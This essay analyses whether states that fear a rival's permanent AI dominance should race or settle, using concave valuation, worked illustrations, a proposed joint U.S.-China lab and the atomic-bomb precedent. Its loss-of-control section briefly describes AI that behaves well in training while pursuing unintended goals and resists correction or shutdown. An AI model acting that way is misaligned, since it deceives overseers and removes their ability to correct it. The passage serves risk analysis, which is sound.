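# Fear of a rival's permanent victory as a reason to seek dominance in advanced AI

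## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Since the Second World War, states have built new weapons out of fear that a hostile power might win a lasting victory, and the same fear now drives policy on artificial intelligence. Developers in the United States and China are working on increasingly general AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual task, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Some strategists believe the first state to control such systems could gain dominance, or hegemony, a position in which one state or alliance can impose its will on all others.

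A government that believes this has two broad options. One is to race, speeding up its own AI development to reach decisive capabilities before the rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain that a racing government avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow the rival's.

The rivals can instead negotiate a settlement in which they share control of the future or restrain themselves together. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a joint frontier AI laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal governance rights, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at about the same time. They concede that each side would worry that the other was racing in secret, and they cite the verification rules of the New START nuclear treaty as a precedent.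 Some kind of settlement is a real possibility. In November 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

This government fears rival lock-in above all other outcomes. In rival lock-in, the adversary wins and its rule becomes permanent. Either racing or settling could lead to it, since a state can lose a race and a settlement can fail. The probability that a settlement fails and ends in rival lock-in is called the breakdown risk.

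### Concave valuation

Under a concave valuation, each further improvement counts for less, so a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Suppose a state values a share *x* of the world's future resources at √*x*, so that everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. Going from nothing to half then adds about 0.71, and going from half to everything adds only about 0.29. A coin-flip between everything and nothing is worth 0.5 on average, so the state prefers a guaranteed half, which is worth about 0.71. It would even prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the coin-flip, since √0.25 is 0.5. A state with a linear valuation, for which twice as much is always twice as good, would be indifferent between the coin-flip and a guaranteed half.

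*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) uses a different concave function, the logarithm, to value shares of a future in which AI multiplies total resources a thousandfold. If two actors start with half each, an actor that keeps its half ends up with 1,000 times its original holdings, and an actor that takes 90% ends up with 1,800 times. In base-10 logarithms, those gains are 3.0 and about 3.26. Taking 90% therefore adds less than a tenth to the gain from an even split, and the attempt might start a war. Drexler's case for cooperation also depends on the claim that one actor's larger resources need not threaten another's security, which he states without arguing for it at length. Anyone who fears rival lock-in doubts this claim. The logarithm also falls without limit as a share shrinks towards zero, so an actor with this valuation would regard losing everything as worse than any gain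 could make up for.

Whether a concave value curve makes someone cautious depends on what they apply it to. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, observes that any smooth concave curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Human affairs may be a tiny part of the universe, so someone who applies the curve to the value of the whole universe will behave much like someone who values outcomes linearly, and will accept large gambles. They will be cautious only if they apply the curve to something smaller, such as the difference humanity makes or the fate of one nation.

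The series gives illustrative figures on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A pleasant, just society that never leaves the solar system scores 0.8 on a view with a low ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a linear view. If that society were already guaranteed, someone who held the first view would risk extinction for the best future only if the chance of getting it were above 80%. Someone who held the linear view would accept a chance of one in 5,000.

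### Other ways of fearing the worst

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Someone following it would take a guaranteed tenth of the world's resources over a gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of everything and a 1 in 1,000 chance of nothing. Someone who values resources by their square root would take the gamble, because they value it at 0.999 and the guaranteed tenth at 0.32. Maximin also provides no basis for choosing between policies with the same worst outcome. If rival lock-in is the worst possible result of both racing and settling, someone with a concave valuation can still compare how likely it is under each policy, but someone following maximin cannot use that difference to choose.

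A downside-focused view in practice prioritizes making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones better. The term comes from Gloor (2021), *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. The definition includes "in practice" because whether a view qualifies depends partly on the facts, such as how much harm people can prevent compared with how much good they can create. Suffering-focused views, which give primary or special weight to preventing suffering, usually qualify. So do some views that are mainly about equality or preventing violations of rights.

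People with these views worry especially about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Gloor asks the reader to imagine two scenarios, each with a 10% probability. In one, life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, with poverty, illness and factory farms. In the other, intelligent life spreads through space and creates vast populations that mostly suffer. Reducing the probability of the second scenario by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than replacing the first entirely with a paradise. A future with a huge population in which 99% flourish and 1% suffer greatly would also count as an s-risk.

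Concave valuation can lead to a downside-focused view, depending on how goods and bads are combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who totals goods and bads separately and caps how much each total can count. Suppose that one star system's worth of goods already reaches at least half the cap, and that bads count symmetrically. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something terrible, that one star system's worth of bads cancels at least half of the maximum value that all the civilisation's goods can reach. Someone who values the future this way will care almost entirely about eliminating the bads. If they instead subtracted bads from goods before applying the cap, the same bads would barely affect the future's value.

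All of these outlooks can recommend the same policy for different reasons. A concave valuer may fear rival lock-in because it would forfeit nearly everything worth having, while a suffering-focused altruist may fear it because a permanent tyranny might torment enormous numbers of people, animals or digital minds. If the rival's rule were stifling but mild, the altruist would have much less reason to fear it, but the concave valuer might fear it just as much. The two may also disagree about human extinction, which a concave valuer will normally rank among the worst outcomes and which some suffering-focused people consider better than a future full of misery.

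### Decisive advantage, lock-in and loss of control

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who take the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reconstruct the argument that AGI would provide one. AGI systems could do most or all of the work that humans do now, including scientific research. Large numbers of them would speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would translate into military superiority. The lead might grow quickly if each generation of AI systems built a better successor, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Losing an ordinary competition to a richer or better armed state is much less frightening, because other countries can still resist that state together and may catch up in time.

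The holder of such an advantage might use it briefly, sparingly or never. Lock-in is the further step in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of ruling values, becomes permanent or nearly so. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes two ways the values that govern the world could stop changing. One immortal power might take over and forbid any departure from its values, or competition among many parties might settle on whichever values survive best. Rival lock-in is an example of the first. Tyrannies have ended when rulers died, subjects revolted or foreign armies invaded, but a world regime that relied on loyal AI for its police, soldiers and administration might have little to fear from any of these.

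People have some choice over when lock-in happens. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that international agreements on AI regulation, or caps on computing power, could delay AGI, giving people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. A settlement between rivals might therefore serve to delay lock-in as well as to divide the gains.

Loss of control means that advanced AI escapes human direction and humans are disempowered or killed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why this could happen without malice. Training rewards a system for what it does, and developers mostly cannot tell why it behaves as it does, so a system can behave well in training while pursuing goals that nobody intended. More resources and protection against being switched off are useful for almost any goal. A superintelligence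 might therefore resist correction and harm humans as a side effect of taking what it needs, in which case neither rival would win. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI of some kind would emerge by 2043.

### The usual inference and the case against it

The usual inference is that an actor with a concave valuation should compromise rather than compete for supremacy. Such an actor would gain little by going from a fair share to everything but lose a great deal by going from a fair share to nothing, and a contest for supremacy could end in either result.

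Goldstein and Salib apply this to the United States and China. If both dread permanent domination by the other, they argue, both should grow less willing to race as the contest gets closer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a bargain on a larger scale. Suppose one group would be content with a good society in the Milky Way, and another wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, each gets almost everything it wanted. The essay also warns that such bargains could be ruined if one party extorts another by threatening to create things the other abhors, or if power is concentrated in few hands, which would leave most views unrepresented.

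The opposing argument accepts the same values and disputes the description of the choice. Its premises are these:

1. The rival could win decisively.
2. Its victory would last.
3. Its victory would be among the worst outcomes.
4. Racing makes that victory less likely than a settlement would.
5. Racing does not add other disasters that are as bad.

If all five hold, people who care most about avoiding the worst outcome should want their own side to race, and the more they care, the stronger their reason to want this.

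The first three premises together describe rival lock-in, and advocates of racing seldom separate them. Goldstein and Salib summarise the prevailing logic as holding that whoever first builds AI smarter than humans will dominate the global order, "possibly forever", while the loser faces subjection at best and destruction at worst. But the premises are distinct, since a rival might win decisively and then lose its grip within a generation, or rule for ever but tolerably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify the most common fear as an authoritarian state that uses its advantage to spread human-rights abuses, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control of the population. They add that a government could race purely from national self-interest. The moral case for racing further requires that the world be much better off with one's own side on top.

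The fourth premise is that losing a race is less likely than the breakdown of an agreement, and much public rhetoric takes this for granted. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has worried that an American pause for safety could leave people "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. His remark concerns a pause by one side, whereas the premise is about an agreement that binds both. To support the premise, an advocate has to estimate how likely an actual agreement is to break down, then show that losing a race is less likely, taking into account that racing may make the rival race harder.

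The last premise, as stated, is the most demanding. Rendall and colleagues list war and loss of control among the dangers of a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the misuse of AGI by whoever controls it. An advocate of racing could make the weaker claim that any disasters racing adds are less bad, or less probable, than the ones it averts. Defence Secretary Hegseth argued roughly this when, according to Lawfare, he ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The premise also depends on values as well as facts. Most people would consider a machine takeover that killed everyone at least as bad as rival lock-in, but someone who thinks extinction preferable to endless tyranny might not.

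The cases that follow, from the atomic bomb to current AI strategy, test these premises.

### Who makes the argument

The five premises don't name a country, so any state that fears a rival can adopt them. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, portrays Washington and Beijing as both aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid that the other will get it first. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* argued from the Chinese side some years ago that Beijing had to compete to win because the United States and Russia were in the race, even at the risk of releasing something it could not control.

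Most published versions of the argument are American and concern China. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington's strategy rests on the assumptions that the race for AGI is decisive, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that maximum acceleration is the only rational response. Advocates often present the public with a choice that Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes as one between free, American-made AI with democratic values and a Chinese alternative.

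According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and technology companies have since invoked China to win contracts and resist regulation. The article contrasts this with China's most detailed national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, which focuses on using AI across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly says that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies.

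Chinese discussion is changing, though. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay did not call for slowing down.

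## The footrace example: when aversion to the worst case favours a truce and when it favours a race

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, an AI model about as capable as OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Responding in March, Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a much stronger model, o3. But their main argument, that rivals should become less willing to race as the contest gets closer, would apply even if China had caught up.

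Goldstein and Salib ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile mark, with the opponent still at mile 0, will almost certainly win and may reasonably run. If both runners start level and can only win or lose, each should run as fast as possible. But if they can agree to cancel the race, so that nobody collects the prize and nobody dies, Goldstein and Salib think cancelling is obviously the best choice.

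In the AI version, the prize is economic and military dominance and the bullet is permanent domination by the other side. As the two sides draw level, the leader's chance of winning falls, which lowers the average value of racing. Ruin also becomes likely, which gives anyone averse to risk another reason not to race. The trailing side already wanted a truce, so parity matters mainly because it gives the leader a reason to agree.

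The runners cancel the race together, but a government often has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use scores to illustrate how advocates of racing see that choice. If neither side races, each scores 3; if both race, each scores 2; if only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject it as a description of AI, but anyone who accepts it will want proof that the rival has stopped racing.

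Parity may also make a truce harder to keep. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the states fear a rival's lead more than they fear catastrophe, the temptation to sprint by cutting corners on safety is greatest when they are evenly matched. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical study of tug-of-war games, quotes an older result by the economists Harris and Vickers, that "efforts increase as the gap between competitors decreases". Both results describe rivals who are not bound by an agreement, so they are compatible with the claim that both rivals would gain from one. But if a short sprint could win the race, cheating brings the largest gain at parity, which is also when a truce is worth most.

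### Races with momentum

Goldstein and Salib consider an objection to their footrace example. The first runner across the finish line gets the same prize whether she wins by an inch or a mile. AI competition has no finish line, as a later Lawfare article also pointed out, and a bigger lead may bring a bigger reward. They suppose that a state whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might capture an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. This could happen if advanced AI sped up growth and the state reinvested the proceeds in better AI.

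In such a race, each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a state should race harder the further ahead it is. The value of a lead rises most slowly when two rivals are level, so an extra investment then gains little, and the opponent can match it.

This argument is less convincing than the footrace. A state that invests at parity also moves towards the steep part of the curve, and if momentum is strong, the first state to get there may be impossible to catch. Some economists who model war assume that extra effort matters most when the two sides are equal, because a small addition can then decide the outcome. Whether that holds for AI depends on how much a small lead can achieve before the rival responds.

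Momentum can also offset some of a state's caution. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, a guaranteed 5% lead is worth 5 and a 10% lead is worth 20, so an even chance of a 10% lead or no lead is worth 10 on average. A state that values these payoffs linearly takes the gamble, while one that values them by their square roots is indifferent, because half of √20 equals √5. The comparison leaves out the possibility of falling behind and having momentum help the rival, which matters most to a state that dreads rival lock-in.

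### The joint laboratory

A truce fails if either side can race in secret. Goldstein and Salib (2025) address this problem in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They begin by rejecting disarmament, because giving up frontier AI would mean losing cures, scientific discoveries and wealth along with the weapons, whereas a country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on housing or schools.

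Software offers another way out, because anyone can copy a model at almost no cost. A leading country could let its rival catch up at once by handing over its best model. But a promise to do so is hard to believe, since the leader could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

Their solution is the joint laboratory they had already proposed in March, which would have to be the best in the world. It would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, and they imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek combining as "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, giving it the world's largest stock of computing power. As long as no other laboratory surpassed it, both countries would know they had the best AI available. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values.

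The two countries would also split inference compute roughly equally. This is the computing power used to run finished models. A country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model, so equal access to the model would give it little protection.

Goldstein and Salib's March essay argues that inspectors could police such an arrangement. The most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous industrial sites. Inspectors would only have to establish that nobody had built a better model than the joint laboratory's, rather than examine every American and Chinese model.

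The proposal makes cheating harder than it would be under a pause. A state can break a pause just by continuing its work, but to get ahead of the joint laboratory it would have to outdo many of both countries' best researchers with less computing power. However, a cheating state would start with much of what the laboratory knew. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers because they keep the rivals level, but the same leaks could help a secret project. If AI were by then speeding up its own development, a small improvement might be enough to give that project a growing lead.

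Restraint therefore depends heavily on how quickly cheating is discovered. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can race or hold back, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment. The longer the period, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival reacts.

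Others expect China to cheat however an agreement is designed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the rule of law would make Americans obey an AI agreement, while Communist Party members would ensure that China did not. It compares China's expected conduct with Germany's under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. It adds that China lags in foundation models and advanced hardware, and so would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. The German and Soviet precedents are reasons to expect violations, but neither gave the violator a permanent victory, and the breakdown risk includes only failures that end in rival lock-in.

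### First illustration: settlement as the middle outcome

Whether the risk of a truce breaking down is too high depends on the odds of the race and on how the state values the possible outcomes. The numbers in this example and the next two are invented only to show how the choice works.

Suppose a state's own dominance is worth 100, a settlement that holds is worth 50, and rival lock-in is worth 0. If the state races, it wins 60% of the time and otherwise suffers rival lock-in. For a linear valuer, racing is worth 60, more than even a completely secure settlement. A square-root valuer scores dominance at 10 and the settlement at about 7.07. Racing is then worth 6, so this valuer takes a secure settlement.

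If the settlement has a breakdown risk of *b*, it is worth 7.07 × (1 − *b*) to the square-root valuer. That falls below 6 once *b* exceeds about 15%, and the square-root valuer then races too.

The table shows the highest breakdown risk that actors who value the outcomes differently would accept before choosing to race. The last column gives the limit as curvature increases, where a settlement is worth almost as much as dominance.

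| Chance of winning the race | Linear | Square root | Cube root | Extreme curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 29% | 37% | 50% |
| 60% | always races | 15% | 24% | 40% |
| 70% | always races | 1% | 12% | 30% |
| 90% | always races | always races | always races | 10% |

The figures support Goldstein and Salib's claim about parity. A party that values outcomes by the square root of its share, and has an even chance of winning, would accept a settlement with up to a 29% risk of breakdown. The same party with a 90% chance of winning would reject even a secure settlement, like the runner with the head start.

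In this ordering, a more concave value curve never moves anyone from settlement to racing. If values are rescaled so that rival lock-in scores 0, dominance scores 1 and the settlement scores *s*, then racing is worth *p*, the chance of winning, and the settlement is worth (1 − *b*) × *s*. Making the curve more concave while keeping its two ends fixed raises *s* and leaves *p* unchanged, so anyone who already preferred the settlement still does.

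However, the score *s* can never exceed 1, so no amount of curvature makes a settlement better than racing if the settlement is less likely to hold than the racer is to win. With a 60% chance of winning, a breakdown risk above 40% makes racing the better choice at any level of curvature, because the settlement then carries a greater danger of rival lock-in and offers a smaller reward if it succeeds.

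Aversion to losing also widens the range of deals that both sides would accept. Treat the values as shares of the future and suppose the rival has the remaining 40% chance of winning. If both sides are linear valuers, a secure 60–40 split is the only one that neither would reject. If both are square-root valuers, the first side would accept any secure share above 36 and the rival any above 16. Both would therefore prefer a truce to a race if the truce gave the first side between 36 and 84.

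The example has so far assumed that every failed settlement ends in rival lock-in. If the state instead discovers cheating early enough to resume the race with its original 60% chance of winning, a square-root valuer loses nothing by trying the settlement first. If the delay cuts that chance to 30%, it should still settle unless the probability of collapse exceeds about 26%. Inspections can therefore make a settlement worthwhile even if they don't prevent cheating, as long as they expose it in time.

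### Second illustration: dominance as the safer, duller option

Now suppose a settlement that holds is worth 100, the state's own dominance is worth only 50, and rival lock-in is still worth 0. Someone might choose these values if they expect a shared future to be freer and more varied than one run by any single power, including their own. The state wins the race 90% of the time, and the settlement holds 70% of the time. Losing the race and a failed settlement both end in rival lock-in.

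| Valuer | Value of racing | Value of settlement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45 | 70 | Settlement |
| Square root | 6.36 | 7.00 | Settlement |
| Cube root | 3.32 | 3.25 | Racing |

Here curvature favours dominance, which is the safer option because it carries a 10% chance of rival lock-in, compared with 30% under settlement. Settlement could lead to a better outcome, but as the curve bends more, the difference between a good outcome and a very good one shrinks until it matters less than the added risk of lock-in.

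*Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example with a similar structure. Two players each choose between two actions. The first action yields 16 if the other player also chooses it and nothing otherwise. The second yields 7 or 8, depending on what the other player does. If the other player is equally likely to choose either, the first action yields 8 on average and the second 7.5. A player who values each payoff at its square root gives the two actions average values of 2 and about 2.74, and so prefers the second.

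Their game is abstract, but the first action resembles keeping an agreement and the second resembles racing. Fear of exploitation can drive both players away from the arrangement that would benefit them most. Roussel and colleagues find a similar situation in the part of their model they call "Trust", where both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each worries about pausing while the other races on.

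This argument for racing holds only if the state has a large lead. If the state had only a 50% chance of winning, a settlement that held 70% of the time would be better at every level of curvature, because it would be more valuable and less likely to end in rival lock-in. Someone who accepts these values has no reason to race when the odds are even unless they expect most settlements to end in the rival's permanent victory.

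### Third illustration: adding extinction

In the footrace somebody always wins, but an AI race could destroy both sides. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country falling behind might attack the leading country as a last hope of preventing its permanent military supremacy. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that even a state that expects to win might strike first, to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. Extreme fear of a rival's permanent victory can therefore make war more likely. A race could also lead to humans losing control of AI.

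Suppose extinction is worth 0, own dominance 100, a successful settlement 80 and rival lock-in −100. The two policies have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Value | Racing | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dominance | 100 | 30% | 0% |
| Successful settlement | 80 | 0% | 80% |
| Extinction | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Rival lock-in | −100 | 10% | 20% |

On these values, racing is worth 20 and settlement 44. If we multiply all negative values by *k*, so that a larger *k* gives more weight to bad outcomes, racing is worth 30 − 10*k* and settlement 64 − 20*k*. The two are equal when *k* is 3.4, and racing is worth more at any higher *k*.

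Racing scores higher even though it brings dominance only 30% of the time and extinction 60% of the time, because it halves the chance of rival lock-in and this valuation scores extinction at zero. When *k* is 3.4, both policies score −4, so someone at the point of switching to racing already considers both worse than certain extinction.

The result changes if the 60% outcome is a loss of control with a negative value, because of the deaths or any suffering under AI rule, which suffering-focused writers dispute. If it is a tenth as bad as rival lock-in, racing is worth 30 − 16*k* and is better than settlement only if *k* exceeds 8.5. If it is a sixth as bad, racing is worth 30 − 20*k*, and settlement is better by 34 however large *k* is. If loss of control is worse than that, raising *k* increases settlement's advantage.

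A sixth is enough because racing makes loss of control so likely. Compared with settlement, racing removes a 10% chance of rival lock-in but adds a 60% chance of an outcome one-sixth as bad, so the expected harm is the same. This argument supports racing only if losing control to AI would be much less bad than losing to the rival, or if the chance of losing control in a race is well below 60%.

### The general rule

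As a state becomes more averse to the worst outcomes, its choice depends more on which policy makes them less likely and less on differences among the good outcomes. If rival lock-in is the single worst outcome, a sufficiently averse state will choose whichever policy makes lock-in less likely, and will consider the next-worst outcome only if both policies make lock-in equally likely.

Economists have a stricter test for when every risk-averse person should prefer the same policy. It compares how far each policy falls short of a given level of value on average, counting results above that level as zero shortfall. If one policy's average shortfall is no larger than the other's at every level, and smaller at some level, the first policy has second-order stochastic dominance over the second. Nobody with a concave valuation would then prefer the second, however strong or weak their risk aversion.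 "Dominance" here is a mathematical term and doesn't refer to one state's power over others.

To pass the test, a policy must have at least as high an average value as its competitor and no greater chance of the worst outcome. Neither policy passes in any of the three illustrations as first set out. In the first, racing has the higher average value, but a secure settlement avoids rival lock-in. In the second and third, settlement has the higher average value, but racing makes rival lock-in less likely. People with different degrees of aversion to that outcome can therefore reasonably disagree. If the state in the first illustration had won the race only half the time, racing and a secure settlement would both have averaged 50, and the settlement would have passed.

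Pease and Whitmeyer give a related condition for predicting how people's choices will change as they become more risk-averse. They call one action safer than another if its result when wrongly chosen is at least as good as the other's when wrongly chosen, and its result when rightly chosen is no better than the other's when rightly chosen. They prove that greater risk aversion can then never move someone away from the safer action, whatever probabilities that person assigns.

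In the first illustration, settlement is the safer action, even though it might break down. It yields 50 if it succeeds, while racing yields 100, and either can end at 0. In the second illustration, racing is the safer action. It yields 50 if it succeeds, while a settlement yields 100. The same increase in curvature therefore has opposite effects in the two cases.

In the third illustration neither action is safer in this sense, so the way someone becomes more averse also matters. At *k* = 3.5, they prefer racing, which scores −5, to settlement, which scores −6. If they also stop valuing anything above 80, the value of dominance falls to 80 and the score for racing to −11, so they prefer settlement again. If *k* then rises above 4, they switch back to racing. Further increases in *k* don't change this, because racing carries a 10% chance of rival lock-in and settlement a 20% chance.

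To use the rule, a government needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a different rule for choices where nobody knows them. In a race that one side must win, fear of rival lock-in favours racing only if the chance of losing is lower than the breakdown risk. A state with a 90% chance of winning would meet this condition if the breakdown risk were 11%. If the two sides were evenly matched, the breakdown risk would have to exceed 50%. The chance of any other outcome as bad as rival lock-in, such as a machine takeover, has to be added to the chance of losing, which makes the condition harder to meet. Goldstein and Salib expect cooperation to sharply reduce the danger of domination, but they do not estimate how often a joint laboratory would fail.

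## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949: racing Germany, then threatening the Soviet Union

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might make an enormously powerful bomb. Refugee scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build it first. Their fear helped launch the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Some people now want to copy that programme for AI.

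### What the physicists knew about Germany

They had little evidence. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) mentioned only that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. He considered powerful new bombs conceivable but far from certain, and thought they might be too heavy for aircraft. He asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore and more money for laboratory work.

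Seven months later, two refugee physicists in Birmingham made a much more urgent case. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, estimated that more than about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would explode, and that a bomb made from it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb. But all the theory had been published, so German scientists might well have had the same idea, though it was also quite possible that none had.

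Frisch and Peierls also did not expect to find out about a German bomb project in time. A plant for separating uranium-235 might be too small to attract attention, and the best clues they could suggest were German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. They thought that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the most effective reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating enough uranium would take months at best, so a country that waited for proof would start too late. According to Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, all the histories of the period acknowledge that the memorandum helped set up the British and American bomb projects.

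### The case for racing, as it stood in 1939 to 1942

On this evidence the case for racing was strong. Germany had excellent scientists, a large chemical industry and access to uranium. The Allies would have wasted money and talent if they built a bomb and Germany did not, but if only Germany built one, Hitler could destroy one city after another without fear of retaliation. Even an adviser who gave Germany a one-in-ten chance of success could reasonably have recommended a crash programme.

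Nobody could offer Germany a settlement instead of racing it to the bomb. Hitler had broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, and Britain was at war with Germany from September 1939. If Frisch and Peierls were right about the size of a uranium separation plant, inspectors could easily have missed one. The only alternative to racing was therefore to not build a bomb and hope that Germany failed to build one.

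Racing was also unlikely to spur Germany on if it stayed secret. Frisch and Peierls wanted strict secrecy because a rumour might set German scientists thinking along the right lines. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was campaigning against nuclear weapons when he wrote *Has Man a Future?* (1961), but he still thought that nobody could blame the scientists for finding the work urgent.

The weakest part of the case was technical. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which took the Americans vast factories and about three years to produce. Had Frisch and Peierls known this, a wartime German bomb would have looked much less likely and much harder to hide. They warned that the critical size was their one uncertain figure and proposed to settle it by first separating a small amount of uranium. A government could therefore begin the race at little expense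 and reconsider as it learned more.

The argument did not depend on a Nazi victory being permanent. The Nazis were murdering people by the million, and a decade of their rule across Europe would have been among the worst outcomes in history even if it had then collapsed. The argument also did not call for dominance. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb, recalled in a 1985 essay quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) that he wanted the bomb only to make sure that Germany would not use one. For that, the Allies needed a bomb at about the same time as Germany, but they did not need to keep it from everyone else.

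### Why the work went on

By then Germany had largely stopped trying to build a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale and mainly aimed at a reactor. The Americans, who were expanding their own effort that year, later learned this from Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its members seized physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far from building one. In April 1945 they dismantled an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch; it had never sustained a chain reaction.

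For more than two years, the Allies rushed to build a bomb before Germany, which had almost stopped working on one. Their fear had been reasonable in 1940, but it lasted long after the facts had changed because they could not judge Germany's progress from their own.

Rotblat had begun to doubt the American bomb project before he learned that Germany had abandoned its own. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When the news about Germany reached him late in 1944,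 he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Many of his colleagues told him they were staying to see whether their calculations were right. Some said they hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others that they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. They could not easily have discussed his example, because the security service forbade him to explain why he was leaving and he had to pretend it was out of worry for his wife in Poland.

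Some scientists tried to change the policy. In June 1945 seven of them signed the Franck Report, which Russell summarises in his 1961 book. They warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries might catch up in three or four years. Many of their colleagues wanted the United States to explode a bomb in a desert, after a public announcement, and then hand control of nuclear energy to an international authority.

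The United States instead bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and Stalin launched a crash programme the same month. A Soviet project already existed, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the use of the bomb sped it up. The race against Germany had thus helped to start one with the Soviet Union. In 1940 that risk was remote and well worth taking to stop Hitler, but by the end of 1944 it was imminent and Germany was no longer a danger.

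### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science and helped lead the bomb project, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security after that.

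In March 1946 a government committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for international control of atomic energy. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch made its terms stricter. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman was unwilling to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

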